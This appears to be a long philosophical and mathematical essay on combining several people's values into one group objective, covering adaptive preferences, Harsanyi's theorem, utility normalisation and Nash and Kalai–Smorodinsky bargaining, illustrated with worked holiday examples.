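Moral philosophers have debated a version of this question for a single person. If a good life consists in satisfied desires, a person can improve their life by changing the world to fit their desires or by changing their desires to fit the world. The best-known example in this debate comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences that adjust in this way to what is available "adaptive preferences".

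In the title chapter of *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), Elster asked why social choice should aim to satisfy people's wants if a process that pre-empts the choice may have shaped those wants. For a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants, keeping the fox away from the grapes causes no loss of welfare, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was sure he couldn't have them.

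In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton identified two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that if people's preferences can adapt without limit, they will be satisfied whatever anyone does, so the instruction to satisfy them gives no guidance. Ana's function that scores everything at 1 has the same defect. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. Holton allowed that a Stoic or Buddhist who deliberately trains their desires to fit the world may be entirely rational. Such a person wants to have those desires, whereas the fox's desires shift without his knowledge.

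Adding desires that are easy to satisfy can be as suspect as removing those that are hard. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug. The addict wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection and always has plenty of the drug. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful, and neither is the desire if the addict satisfies it within the hour. Some theories of welfare add satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, weighted by their strength. On such a theory, if each injection counts for 10 and each day's regret at being an addict counts for −3, the drug adds 7 a day, or 2,555 a year. Parfit found it implausible that the drug would make the person's life better.

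Parfit considered ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony would also prefer not to have the desire for the agony to stop, and that desire surely counts. He instead counted only global preferences, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference, both before and after the first injection, is not to be an addict. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that judging people's lives by how satisfied they are with them is equivalent to Parfit's global theory, and that only this theory lets people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well.

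Global preferences give no protection if they change too. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, imagines brain surgery that makes people desire everything that actually happens. It shows how a mild preference for achievable desires can lead to endorsing the machine. If we judge a change of desires by the old desires, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including growing up. If we judge by the new ones, each possible new desire supports its own adoption, and it is tempting to break the tie by choosing the more achievable desire, such as taking up woodworking rather than going to Mars. But if more achievable desires are better, then desires that are already satisfied are best, and the machine gives people a great many of these.

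The paper considers whether requiring coherence could block this conclusion, perhaps by allowing only changes that coherently extend a person's present desires. It finds this requirement too strict in some cases, since few adults' desires are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five. It finds it too lax in others, since a person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. The paper's own solution is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more desirable its object is, so people's desires no longer settle what is good for them. A group that adopted this solution would have to agree on what is desirable, and disagreement about that may be why it needed to combine values.

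Some philosophers think that changing people's preferences can be right. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke described a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and whose parents might reasonably encourage painting or sport instead. She also described a couple much like Ana and Ben, who want to honeymoon together but can't afford both the sea, which one wants, and the mountains, which the other wants. Zinke thought that a friend should try to change the preferences of one or both. But she balked at a machine that would change everyone's preferences about everything to match the facts. If the number of fish in the Amazon were even, for example, everyone would strongly want it to be even.

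To separate these cases, Zinke suggested satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only where satisfaction is impossible. She doubted that a theory that values only satisfied preferences could justify this order, because it seems to rest on respect for people's autonomy. The couple in her example had no lake to go to, and if there had been one, her rule would have given a friend much less reason to try to change anyone's preferences. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a related point about people who are already happy. Taking a pill that replaced someone's career, goals and loved ones with more satisfying attachments could be worse for them if they preferred to keep the old ones.

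In all these examples, somebody's desires change, but a group can adopt an easily satisfied function without changing what its members want. If Ana and Ben adopt Ana's function and drive to the mountains, the function is fully satisfied but Ben still wants the sea. A philosopher who thinks that the fox has lost nothing could not say the same of Ben. So even someone who accepts every kind of adaptation in a single person has no reason yet to choose a group's values because they are easy to satisfy.

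### What ease is good for

Goetz's most natural defence was that people revise their surface values to reduce conflict. He said he did this consciously, and he believed other thoughtful people did too. The habit seems to vary by subject. *Value systematization*, an essay on how values become coherent, observes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their tastes in food. It adds that AI systems may systematise their values much less than humans do.

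Even where people do revise their values, reducing conflict is a poor guide to which value they should drop. Consider a smoker who values smoking, health, football with her children and the company of friends who smoke, all at full strength. Suppose smoking has a weight of −0.5 with health and 0.6 with her friends' company, health has a weight of 0.4 with football, and the other pairs are unrelated. Her conflict is −0.5. If she gives up smoking, it rises to −0.4. If she stops caring about health, it falls to −0.6. By Goetz's measure she should keep smoking and stop caring about her health, because smoking's positive weight with her friends' company is larger than health's with football. People who quit usually do so because, on reflection, they care more about their health than about cigarettes. The measure doesn't account for that judgement unless the strengths already reflect it.

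A group can respect such revisions by combining the values that members hold after they have thought things over. The members then revise their own values, and nobody else is entitled to do it for them just because the result would be easier to satisfy. Goetz also suggested that supporters of coherent extrapolated volition might want low conflict because it is a property of human values. But a combined system could share that property with its members without agreeing with them about anything. For example, a hermit's values may be as free of conflict as Ana's, but he could still be the wrong person to plan her holiday.

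The argument from limited agents is stronger. Goetz said that agents with conflicting values waver, and an agent that wavers may get less of what it wants than one with a simpler aim. To take account of this, one can score a combined system by what the members receive when a real agent tries to follow it:

score = mean of the members' utilities for what the agent actually does

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to weigh both their wishes but argue over the details until they have lost a fraction c of the holiday's value. The lake is then worth 0.7 × (1 − c) to each. If the winner of a draw would book at once, the draw is better when c exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The commenter's ideal advisers would recommend the draw in that case, because Ana and Ben would get more of what they want from it. The formula also explains why Ana shouldn't adopt the function that scores everything at 1, since an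 agent that follows it might do anything, even though it is the easiest function to maximise.

Ana and Ben could also argue less without giving up either person's wishes. Once they work out that the lake is best, they can adopt the rule "go to the lake", which is simpler than either of their value systems and still gives each of them 0.7. They would have to reconsider if the lake flooded. Goetz himself mentioned a technique that reduces an agent's wavering without changing its values. Designers combine the pull of different goals so that the agent keeps to its current course until another becomes clearly better.

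Stability also matters for representation, because a faithful combination is of little use if the agent that adopts it soon drifts away from it. An agent that maximises Ana and Ben's average function has no motive to replace it with the function of a randomly chosen member, because the lake scores 0.7 under its current function and the random draw scores only 0.5. An agent that adjusts its values to reduce conflict, as Goetz thought people do, might well drift.

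But drift isn't always a reason to prefer his alternative. In the cooking example, an average that drifts ends up as either the thrifty member's system or the hospitable member's, so adopting a random member's system means starting where the drift would end. If a couple like Ana and Ben chose the lake for some years before one person's wishes took over, each would get 0.7 a year at first and expect 0.5 a year after that. As long as the change itself did them little harm, they would do better than if they had drawn lots at the start.

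The danger is greater when the drift leads to a system that no member holds. Suppose a village has three households. One runs a boat hire and cares about the clean river, another runs a stable and cares about quiet lanes, and the third runs a cider press and cares about old orchards. Each holds its business and its cause at full strength. The three causes support each other with a weight of 0.3. Each business supports its own household's cause with a weight of 0.3 but clashes with the other two causes at −0.35, and the weight between any two businesses is zero. These weights can be correlations, and each household is at a strict optimum with a conflict of −0.3.

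The average holds all six values at a third of full strength, with a conflict of about 0.03. An agent that starts there and reduces conflict will end with the three causes at full strength, no concern for any business and a conflict of −0.9. This system is perfectly stable and far better by Goetz's measure than any household's own, yet every household has lost its livelihood.

Whether the households should have drawn lots instead depends on what they care about most. Suppose a household's score is the share of its concerns that the final system includes. A draw would give each household a one-in-three chance of getting everything it wants and otherwise nothing, for an expected score of ⅓. If business and cause matter equally, each household scores ½ after the drift, which is better than the draw. If the business makes up four fifths of what a household cares about, it scores only 1/5 after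 the drift, so the draw would have been better. Stability matters a good deal here, but only because the households stand to lose things they want, so a stable system that had ignored them from the beginning would have been no improvement.

Ease can still break a tie between systems that serve the members equally well. If Ana and Ben both score two lakes at 0.7, and a trip to one takes half as long to arrange, they should go to that one. Breaking ties this way doesn't lead to the desire machine, because ease never outweighs anything Ana or Ben wants.

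## Weighted sums and the problem of scale

The average used to pick the lake for Ana and Ben is the simplest weighted sum, because it gives every member's utility function the same weight. Weighted sums make uncertainty easy to handle. A gamble's expected score on the sum is the weighted sum of its expected scores for the members, so one can calculate the expected score for Ana and for Ben separately, then weight and add the results. The ratio of two weights also determines how much one member may lose for another's gain. If Ana's weight is twice Ben's, the group should accept any plan in which Ben loses less than two units of utility for each unit that Ana gains.

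Besides being convenient, the weighted sum has a theorem behind it that seems to leave a group little choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), whose paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* appeared when many economists had given up adding people's utilities together. Abram Bergson had proposed that each person choose whatever formula for social welfare suited their ethical judgements. Harsanyi proved that three conditions restrict the choice to one kind of formula. Each member must have coherent preferences between lotteries, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The group must have coherent preferences in the same sense. And if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility function then has the form

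group utility = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the members' functions, c₁ and c₂ are their weights, and c₀ is a constant that affects no choice.

To see why, suppose Ana and Ben can also rent a farmhouse on the plain, which each of them scores at 0.5. Both are indifferent between the farmhouse and a coin toss between the mountains and the sea, so the group must be indifferent too. Its score for the farmhouse must then be halfway between its scores for the mountains and the sea, as it is in every weighted sum. If the group scored the farmhouse any higher, it would prefer the farmhouse to the coin toss, although neither Ana nor Ben does.

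*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives the general proof, which finds a preference of this kind whenever the group's function is not a weighted sum. The proof treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each option, and so as an arrow in a space with one dimension per option. It subtracts from the group's list the closest weighted sum of the members' lists and a constant list. Any remainder is at right angles to all of those lists. The proof then starts with a lottery that gives every option an equal chance and nudges the chances in proportion to the remainder. The chances still add up to 1 because the remainder is at right angles to the constant list, and no member's expected score changes because the remainder is at right angles to the members' lists. But the group's expected score rises by the size of the nudge times the remainder's squared length. The group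 would then prefer the nudged lottery to the original while every member was indifferent, which the third condition forbids, so the remainder must be zero.

With the farmhouse as a fourth option, the only possible nudge moves probability to the farmhouse in equal amounts from the mountains and the sea, or back again. If the mountains and the sea each fall from 0.25 to 0.2 and the farmhouse rises from 0.25 to 0.35, Ana and Ben both still expect 0.55.

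As stated, the third condition permits negative weights, so a group that wanted to minimise its members' total utility would satisfy it. Hänni shows that nobody needs a negative weight if the group must also rate an option at least as good as another whenever every member does. Zero weights remain possible, so a permanent dictatorship by Ana still qualifies. Requiring the group to side with a member's preference whenever nobody else objects would exclude it.

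The conditions themselves are open to doubt. Hänni suspects that some groups may properly hold preferences that none of their parts hold, and thinks there are reasons to accept the third condition only when the members' preferences concern their own welfare. Adding scores becomes awkward when members care about each other. Suppose Ben scores a holiday by his own enjoyment, while Ana scores it by the mean of her enjoyment and Ben's. The plain sum then gives Ben's enjoyment a weight of 1.5 and Ana's a weight of 0.5, so his enjoyment counts three times as much as hers because she cares about him.

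Someone who accepts all three conditions still has to find the weights. The theorem gives no reason to prefer weights of 1 and 1 to weights of 1 and 1,000.

### The missing unit

The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so Ben can multiply all his numbers by 10 without changing his preferences. But doing so changes which option has the highest sum.

| Option | Ana | Ben, multiplied by 10 | Sum |
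|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sea | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lake | 0.7 | 7 | 7.7 |

The sea now wins with 10, when previously the lake won with 1.4. The lake's lead is fairly robust, since the lake comes first for any multiplier between about 0.43 and 2.33. Outside that range, one member gets their favourite and the other gets nothing. Adding 10 to all of Ben's numbers would not have changed the winner, because every option's total would rise by the same amount.

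A sum therefore requires comparing the sizes of different people's gains and losses in utility, but not their levels of utility. Harsanyi (2008) explained the distinction in the dictionary article *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. To decide which friend should have a spare concert ticket, one asks who would gain most from it, which requires comparing gains. John Rawls's principle that a society should do the best it can for its worst-off members requires comparing levels, because somebody has to identify who is worst off.

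Harsanyi thought that people can make such comparisons, if imperfectly. He held that a person's utility depends on their situation and on psychological characteristics that come from their genes, education and experience. If the same general law connects these things for everybody, one can estimate how much Ben would gain from the sea by asking how much someone with his characteristics would gain. Nobody knows this law in detail, and Harsanyi expected frequent mistakes, especially about people from unfamiliar cultures, but he maintained that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. His example of a very hard case was a group who claim to greatly enjoy some esoteric abstract art. An outsider who feels nothing in front of it may be unable to tell whether the group enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

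Another complaint, which Harsanyi traced to Arrow and Rawls, is that the numbers measure only attitudes to gambling. Ana's 0.7 for the lake could mean that she loves it, or that she likes it only moderately and dislikes risk. This is a serious problem if the sum is meant to measure welfare, but less so if it is only meant to represent preferences, since Ana's dislike of risk is one of her preferences.

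Estimating everyone's psychology is hardly practical for a large group. Anyone who trains a single reward model on many people's choices faces the same lack of a common unit. Normalisation is tempting because it provides a mechanical rule for setting the scale.

### Equal range or equal variance

Range normalisation sets each member's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ana's and Ben's scores already follow this rule. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that no other comparison is possible if utility merely represents the strength of preferences. But Amartya Sen pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting each member's worst option at 0 and making the scores for all the options add up to 1.

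The choice of normalisation rule matters when members' scores are distributed differently. Suppose there are ten equally likely options. Carla scores one of them 1 and the rest 0. Dev scores five others 1 and the rest 0. A normalisation rule scales each member's scores so that everyone has the same spread by some chosen measure, so a member whose scores vary less by that measure gets a larger weight.

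| Quantity made equal | Carla | Dev | Carla's weight ÷ Dev's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus mean | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Mean minus worst (Sen's alternative) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation (variance normalisation) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Mean gap between two random options | 0.18 | 0.5 | 2.78 |
| Mean distance from the median | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Carla's mean is 0.1, so her variance is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 and her standard deviation is 0.3. Under range normalisation, Carla's favourite ties with Dev's five. Under variance normalisation, her favourite scores 3.33 and each of his scores 2, so it takes two people with Dev's tastes to outvote her.

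*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) defends variance normalisation. It mostly discusses one person who is uncertain between moral theories. This is formally the same problem as combining many people's values, with the theories as members and the person's confidence in each theory as its weight. The paper argues that normalisation should aim for "equal say", meaning that members with equal weight should have equal influence over decisions.

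Its example against equal ranges is Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Equal ranges make a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer at the door, although she is almost certain that she should lie to save her family. A theory that puts nearly every option at one end of its scale or the other outweighs a theory with a few remote extremes. The same would happen with people. If Ben dreads one very unlikely disaster, equal ranges compress his ordinary preferences into a small part of the scale, where they have little influence.

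Two positive arguments also support equal variance. A function that gives every option the same score has no effect on a sum, so one can measure a member's say by the distance from their function to the nearest constant one. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say requires equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to different rules. If only the largest gap between the two functions' scores counts, equal say requires equal ranges, and if one adds up all the gaps, it requires equal mean distance from the median. The paper uses straight-line distance because it treats every direction in the space alike, but notes that this is not obviously right.

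The other argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how the other members' scores will fall, and we increase Carla's weight slightly. Take two options that she scores d apart. The chance that her extra weight reverses the group's choice between them is proportional to d, and if it does, she gains d. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance of her scores. So if everyone's scores have the same variance, everyone gets the same expected benefit from a little more weight. If we counted only the chance of changing the result, we would instead equalise the mean gap between two options' scores.

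The paper developed these arguments for moral theories, but they are more persuasive about people, since one can be unfair to a person but hardly to a theory. Under these arguments, representing people means giving them equal influence, however much each of them cares. If Ben really does care ten times as much as Ana about where they go, normalising removes that difference.

### What equal variance rewards

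Carla gets extra weight because few options please her. One defence is that if options were chosen at random, Dev would like half of them and she would like only a tenth. But her advantage has no upper limit. If she liked one option in a thousand and Dev still liked half, her weight would be about 16 times his. If she liked one in a million, it would be 500 times his, and hundreds of people with tastes like Dev's could not outvote her.

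The voting-power argument doesn't remove this worry, because it averages over options as though they turned up at random. Among random options, Carla's influence is modest because her favourite hardly ever appears. But an agent that maximises the combined function searches for the highest score, and will choose her favourite whenever it is available. If she wants one particular neighbour ruined, a great many people would have to oppose it to outweigh her.

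The weights also depend on how the options are listed. If Carla's favourite is split into five nearly identical cabins, each person now likes 5 of the 14 options, so her advantage disappears. Goetz's pairwise measure of conflict depended in the same way on how the values were listed.

An irrelevant option can distort the result under either rule. Suppose a trip to the desert is added to Ana and Ben's original three options. Ana scores it at 0, the same as the sea, but Ben hates it so much that it would score −9 on his old scale. To fit his scores between 0 and 1 again, he must put the sea at 1, the lake at 0.97, the mountains at 0.9 and the desert at 0. The totals are now 1.9 for the mountains, 1.67 for the lake and 1 for the sea, so adding an option that nobody wants gives Ana her favourite. Equalising variance across the four options also selects the mountains.

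*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes to set the scale once, over all the choices that might ever arise, weighted by how likely they are, so that the desert does no harm by appearing on a particular list. A permanent scale also lets some decisions matter more to one member than to another, which a scale reset for each choice cannot do. When there are only two options, a reset scale gives everyone with a preference the same gap between the two, so the sum becomes a majority vote and Condorcet's cycles can return. But a permanent scale requires somebody to estimate how likely every possible option is, and the paper concedes that people will often have little idea where a given option falls.

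People can still gain influence by lying. If Dev claims to like only one of his five options, his weight rises to equal Carla's, and that option ties with hers at 3.33. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by one of the researchers who looked for a principled normalisation, reports that no method of this kind can combine efficiency with immunity to lying, or with immunity to irrelevant options, unless it has a dictator. The essay concedes that the search in a certain sense failed.

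### Outcomes that no weights select

A weighted sum has limits even when everyone agrees on the scale. Suppose Ana and Ben now score the lake at only 0.45 each. It is still efficient, meaning that no other option is better for one of them without being worse for the other. If Ana has a weight of a and Ben has a weight of 1 − a, the mountains score a, the sea scores 1 − a and the lake scores 0.45. Whatever a is, either the mountains or the sea scores at least 0.5, so no weights select the lake, although Ana and Ben might reasonably settle on it. The Nash product, which multiplies the members' gains, would select it.

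This depends on ruling out lotteries. A coin toss between the mountains and the sea gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each, which both prefer to the lake's 0.45. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post that restates a result by Stuart Armstrong, proves that if the members can mix any two options in any proportion, every efficient choice has the highest score on some weighted sum with no negative weights. A graph with Ana's score on one axis and Ben's on the other shows why. Mixing two options fills in the straight line between them, so the region of possible results has no dents. At any efficient point, a straight line can then touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Without mixing, the lake sits in a dent, below the line that joins the mountains to the sea.

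Under a weighted sum, Ana and Ben's coin toss between the mountains and the sea can tie for best, but it can never be the only best option. With equal weights, the toss has an average score of 0.5, the same as choosing either destination for certain. With unequal weights, either Ana's or Ben's favourite scores highest.

Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, *A fungibility theorem* doesn't assume that the group has coherent preferences. It also proves less, as a commenter on the post pointed out, because a group may choose efficiently every time and still use different weights each time. Suppose Ana and Ben always take the option with the higher minimum score. One year they can have 0.9 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, or 0.6 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. They take the second, which a weighted sum would select only if Ben's weight were at least three times Ana's. The next year their scores are swapped in both options.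 They again take the more equal one, which now requires Ana's weight to be at least three times Ben's, so no fixed weights reproduce both choices.

Another commenter replied that the members can judge whole policies in advance. If Ana and Ben think each year's offers equally likely, their rule gives each an expected 0.55, while an equally weighted sum gives each 0.65, so both should prefer the sum. The first commenter answered that the right weights would still depend on which choices they expected to face, and that a group may have to find the fair solution some other way before it can work out which weights would have produced it.

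### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Suppose the lake is back at 0.7, and Ana is 90 per cent sure that next week will be dry, while Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will be wet. A friend suggests the mountains if it is dry and the sea if it is wet. The weather doesn't affect how much they like either place, so each expects 0.9 from this plan and prefers it to the lake. But a group that maximises their average function will choose the lake whatever chance of dry weather it believes in, because the plan leads to an average of 0.5 in either case. The group must either violate the Pareto condition or stop acting on one set of probabilities and one utility function. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the problem is general. If a group pools its members' probabilities separately from their utilities,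 and respects unanimous probabilities and unanimous preferences, it must take its probabilities from a single member. Philippe Mongin published related impossibility results in 1995 for agents whose choices reveal both their beliefs and their utilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that an efficient plan in these cases multiplies each member's weight by the probability that the member gave to whatever has since happened. If the week turns out dry, equal weights for Ana and Ben become 0.9 and 0.1, and the weighted sum selects the mountains; if it turns out wet, the weights are reversed and the sum selects the sea.

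It is doubtful whether shifting weights represent people well. Ben accepted the plan only because he misjudged the weather, as the duellists misjudged their chances. If his forecasts keep failing, his weight will shrink towards zero, although he wants his holidays as much as ever. The addendum to *A fungibility theorem* raises a related problem. Which weightings look like an improvement to everyone depends on whether one uses people's present beliefs or their earlier ones, and neither is clearly the right choice.

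### How the total is divided

The most common objection to adding utilities is that the total doesn't depend on who gets what. Suppose one holiday gives Ana 1 and Ben 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.5. The first has the higher total, 1.1 compared with 1, and this would be true even if Ben had the worse holiday every year.

Utilitarians usually answer first that equality of money is different from equality of utility. Suppose Ana and Ben divide £100, and each person's utility is the square root of their share in pounds, divided by 10. Total utility is 1 if one of them takes everything and about 1.41 if they split the money equally. The sum favours an equal split because each extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. *The Equality Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, adds that equality is so useful in practice that people may come to think it is good in itself.

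This answer works only while people benefit from money in similar ways. Sen's counterexample is a person whose disability means that they get half as much utility as others from any income. If Ben is that person, the sum is highest when Ana has £80 and he has £20, so he gets less money as well as less utility from it. Range normalisation would restore the equal split, but only by removing the difference between how much utility Ben and Ana get from the same income. *Fair Utilitarianism*, a paper in economics, builds on Harsanyi's approach with a normalisation designed so that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one always raises the total. The choice of scale then achieves part of what critics wanted from a different formula, and it needs a justification based on fairness.

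Harsanyi's own answer was that a moral judgement is the preference a person would have with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben has an expected utility of 0.55 from the unequal holiday and 0.5 from the equal one, and so chooses the unequal one. On this view, adding further caution about ending up as Ben would be a mistake, because the members' utilities already include their attitudes to risk. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, Harsanyi imagined two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. A rule that always favours the worse-off gives the drug to the cancer patient, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong.

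The example is a reason not to give the worst-off absolute priority, but it doesn't show that they should get no extra weight, and many rules give them some priority without making it absolute. Most members also don't really have an equal chance of being anyone. Ana and Ben are in a similar position when they don't know whose turn it will be to have the better offer, and the sum then leaves both of them better off. If Ben already knows that he will always be the one with 0.1, imagining an equal chance gives him much less reason to agree.

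In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the premise that a group should be coherent in the same way as a person. If a group is indifferent between sending Ana and Ben to the mountains and sending them to the sea, coherence requires it to be indifferent between either trip and a coin toss to decide the destination. Diamond thought that a group could reasonably prefer the toss, because it gives both members a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that groups have at least as much reason as individuals to be rational. But a person who tosses a coin between two pleasures has nobody to treat unfairly, so it is not obvious that the same standard applies to groups. Anyone who agrees with Diamond can reject the theorem without being confused about utility.

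Someone who accepts the theorem can still let distribution matter through the members' own preferences. If Ana minds leaving Ben with 0.1 and lowers her score for that holiday from 1 to 0.85, the total falls to 0.95 and the equal holiday wins. But the result then depends on Ana's goodwill. If she were indifferent to Ben, the unequal holiday would win.

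## Weights set by negotiating power

Ben can stay at home, so the unequal holiday needs his consent as well as Ana's goodwill. The 2010 commenter allowed for this kind of leverage by adding "given their relative negotiating power". Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the members' weights, and normalisation sets them without considering what any member could do alone. Bargaining theory instead starts from what the members would get if they failed to agree.

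That fallback is called the disagreement point, and a member's gain from a plan is their score for the plan minus their score for the fallback. Suppose Ana and Ben each score staying at home at 0, and have found two holidays they could take together, a walking tour (P) and a week on a canal boat (Q).

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

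Plan P has the larger sum of utilities, but Q has the larger Nash product, which multiplies the members' gains over the disagreement point. Doubling all of Ben's utilities would double the product for both plans, so Q would still rank first. Unlike the sum, the Nash product therefore doesn't require a common unit for Ana's and Ben's utilities.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a deal if both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He assumed that they could agree on lotteries as well as on definite plans, and that changing the unit of either person's utility makes no difference. He then imposed three conditions:

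- They never settle on a result if another would be better for both.
- If they would choose a result from a large set of possibilities, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- If the possibilities look the same from both sides, both gain equally.

Only one rule meets these conditions, and it selects the result with the highest product of gains. If lotteries are allowed, Ana and Ben can do slightly better by this standard than Q. With a chance t of P and otherwise Q, the product is

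(0.6 + 0.4t) × (0.5 − 0.3t) = 0.3 + 0.02t − 0.12t²

which is highest at t = 1/12. Ana then expects 0.633 and Ben 0.475. A couple who holiday together every year could get the same averages by taking the walking tour once in twelve years.

Nash's proof rescales each person's utility so that their gain at this best point is 1, which makes the point (1, 1). P becomes (1.58, 0.42) and Q becomes (0.95, 1.05), and each pair adds up to 2. No available result can add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would then give a product above 1. Nash can therefore draw a square that contains every available result, is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, the conditions on symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). Removing the results that aren't available can't change the choice,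 so (1, 1) is also the answer to the original problem.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that an axiom of individual rationality can replace the efficiency condition without changing the result. The axiom requires, roughly, that each person gain from the deal.

The proof also yields a pair of weights. Dividing each person's utility by their gain weights Ana by 1/0.633 and Ben by 1/0.475, a ratio of 3 to 4. Under these weights P scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8, Q scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.8, and every lottery between them also scores 3.8. The weighted sum is a simpler objective, but it only ranks Nash's compromise joint first, so an agent that had only the weights could just as well take the walking tour every year.

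Weights work better when the compromise is at a corner of the set of possible outcomes, as in Nash's own example, where Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money.

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
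| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Under Nash's solution, Bill trades Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values more than Jack does, they would gain 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. With weights of 5 for Bill and 12 for Jack, Nash's swap gives a higher weighted total than any other outcome, because each item goes to the person with the higher weighted value for it. This is easy to check by hand for nine items, but maximising the product over many indivisible goods is computationally hard.

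Unlike a weighted sum, Nash's rule can rank a lottery above both of its prizes, as it ranks the 1/12 lottery above P and Q. An agent that used the product as its utility function would not have this preference. The lottery's expected product is 1/12 × 0.2 + 11/12 × 0.3 = 0.292, less than Q's 0.3, so the agent would take the boat every time. An agent that follows Nash's rule has to commit to the draw, because otherwise the rule would favour drawing again whenever the draw produced the walking tour.

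### Equal shares of the best possible gain

Nash's solution can leave a member worse off when one of their options improves. Suppose the walking tour gets better hotels, and Ben's score for it rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The product is now highest when P is chosen for certain. Ben gets 0.4, down from an expected 0.475, even though no option has become worse for him.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and independence from the choice of units. They replaced his condition about smaller sets with monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the most Ana could gain stays the same, and the most Ben can get for each level of Ana's gain never falls, Ben must not end up worse off. These four axioms also leave a unique solution.

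Their rule gives each member the same fraction of the most that member could gain from any agreement. Ana's best is 1 and Ben's is 0.5, so Ana should get twice as much as Ben. A 0.4 chance of P gives Ana 0.76 and Ben 0.38, which is 76 per cent of each member's best. After the hotels improve, Ben's expected score rises to 0.433.

This protection makes the result depend on options that nobody will choose. Suppose Ben thinks of a fishing trip that he would score at 0.8 and Ana at 0. The Nash solution does not change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now measures Ben's score against a highest possible score of 0.8, and his expected score rises from 0.38 to 0.49. Ben can therefore gain by thinking of plans that suit only him, much as the desert trip changed the result under range normalisation.

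Ana prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here and Ben prefers Nash's, so they might well bargain over which one to use. Both sets of axioms look reasonable, and whether it is worse to punish Ben for better hotels or to reward him for the fishing trip can't be decided by mathematics alone.

### How power changes the result

In Nash's solution, a member's power comes mainly from their fallback. Suppose Ana could go away with her sister instead, which she scores at 0.5. Her gain is now her score minus 0.5, and the product of the gains is highest when P has a chance of 17/24, or about 71 per cent. Ana then expects 0.883 and Ben 0.288. Ben's expected score has fallen by two fifths, although the plans and his wishes have not changed.

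But the weights are still 3 and 4, because they depend only on the rate at which a move from Q to P trades Ben's utility for Ana's. Ana's extra power affects only how the tie is broken, which a weighted sum cannot express. If the set of possibilities were curved, each compromise on it would have its own rate of exchange and so its own weights.

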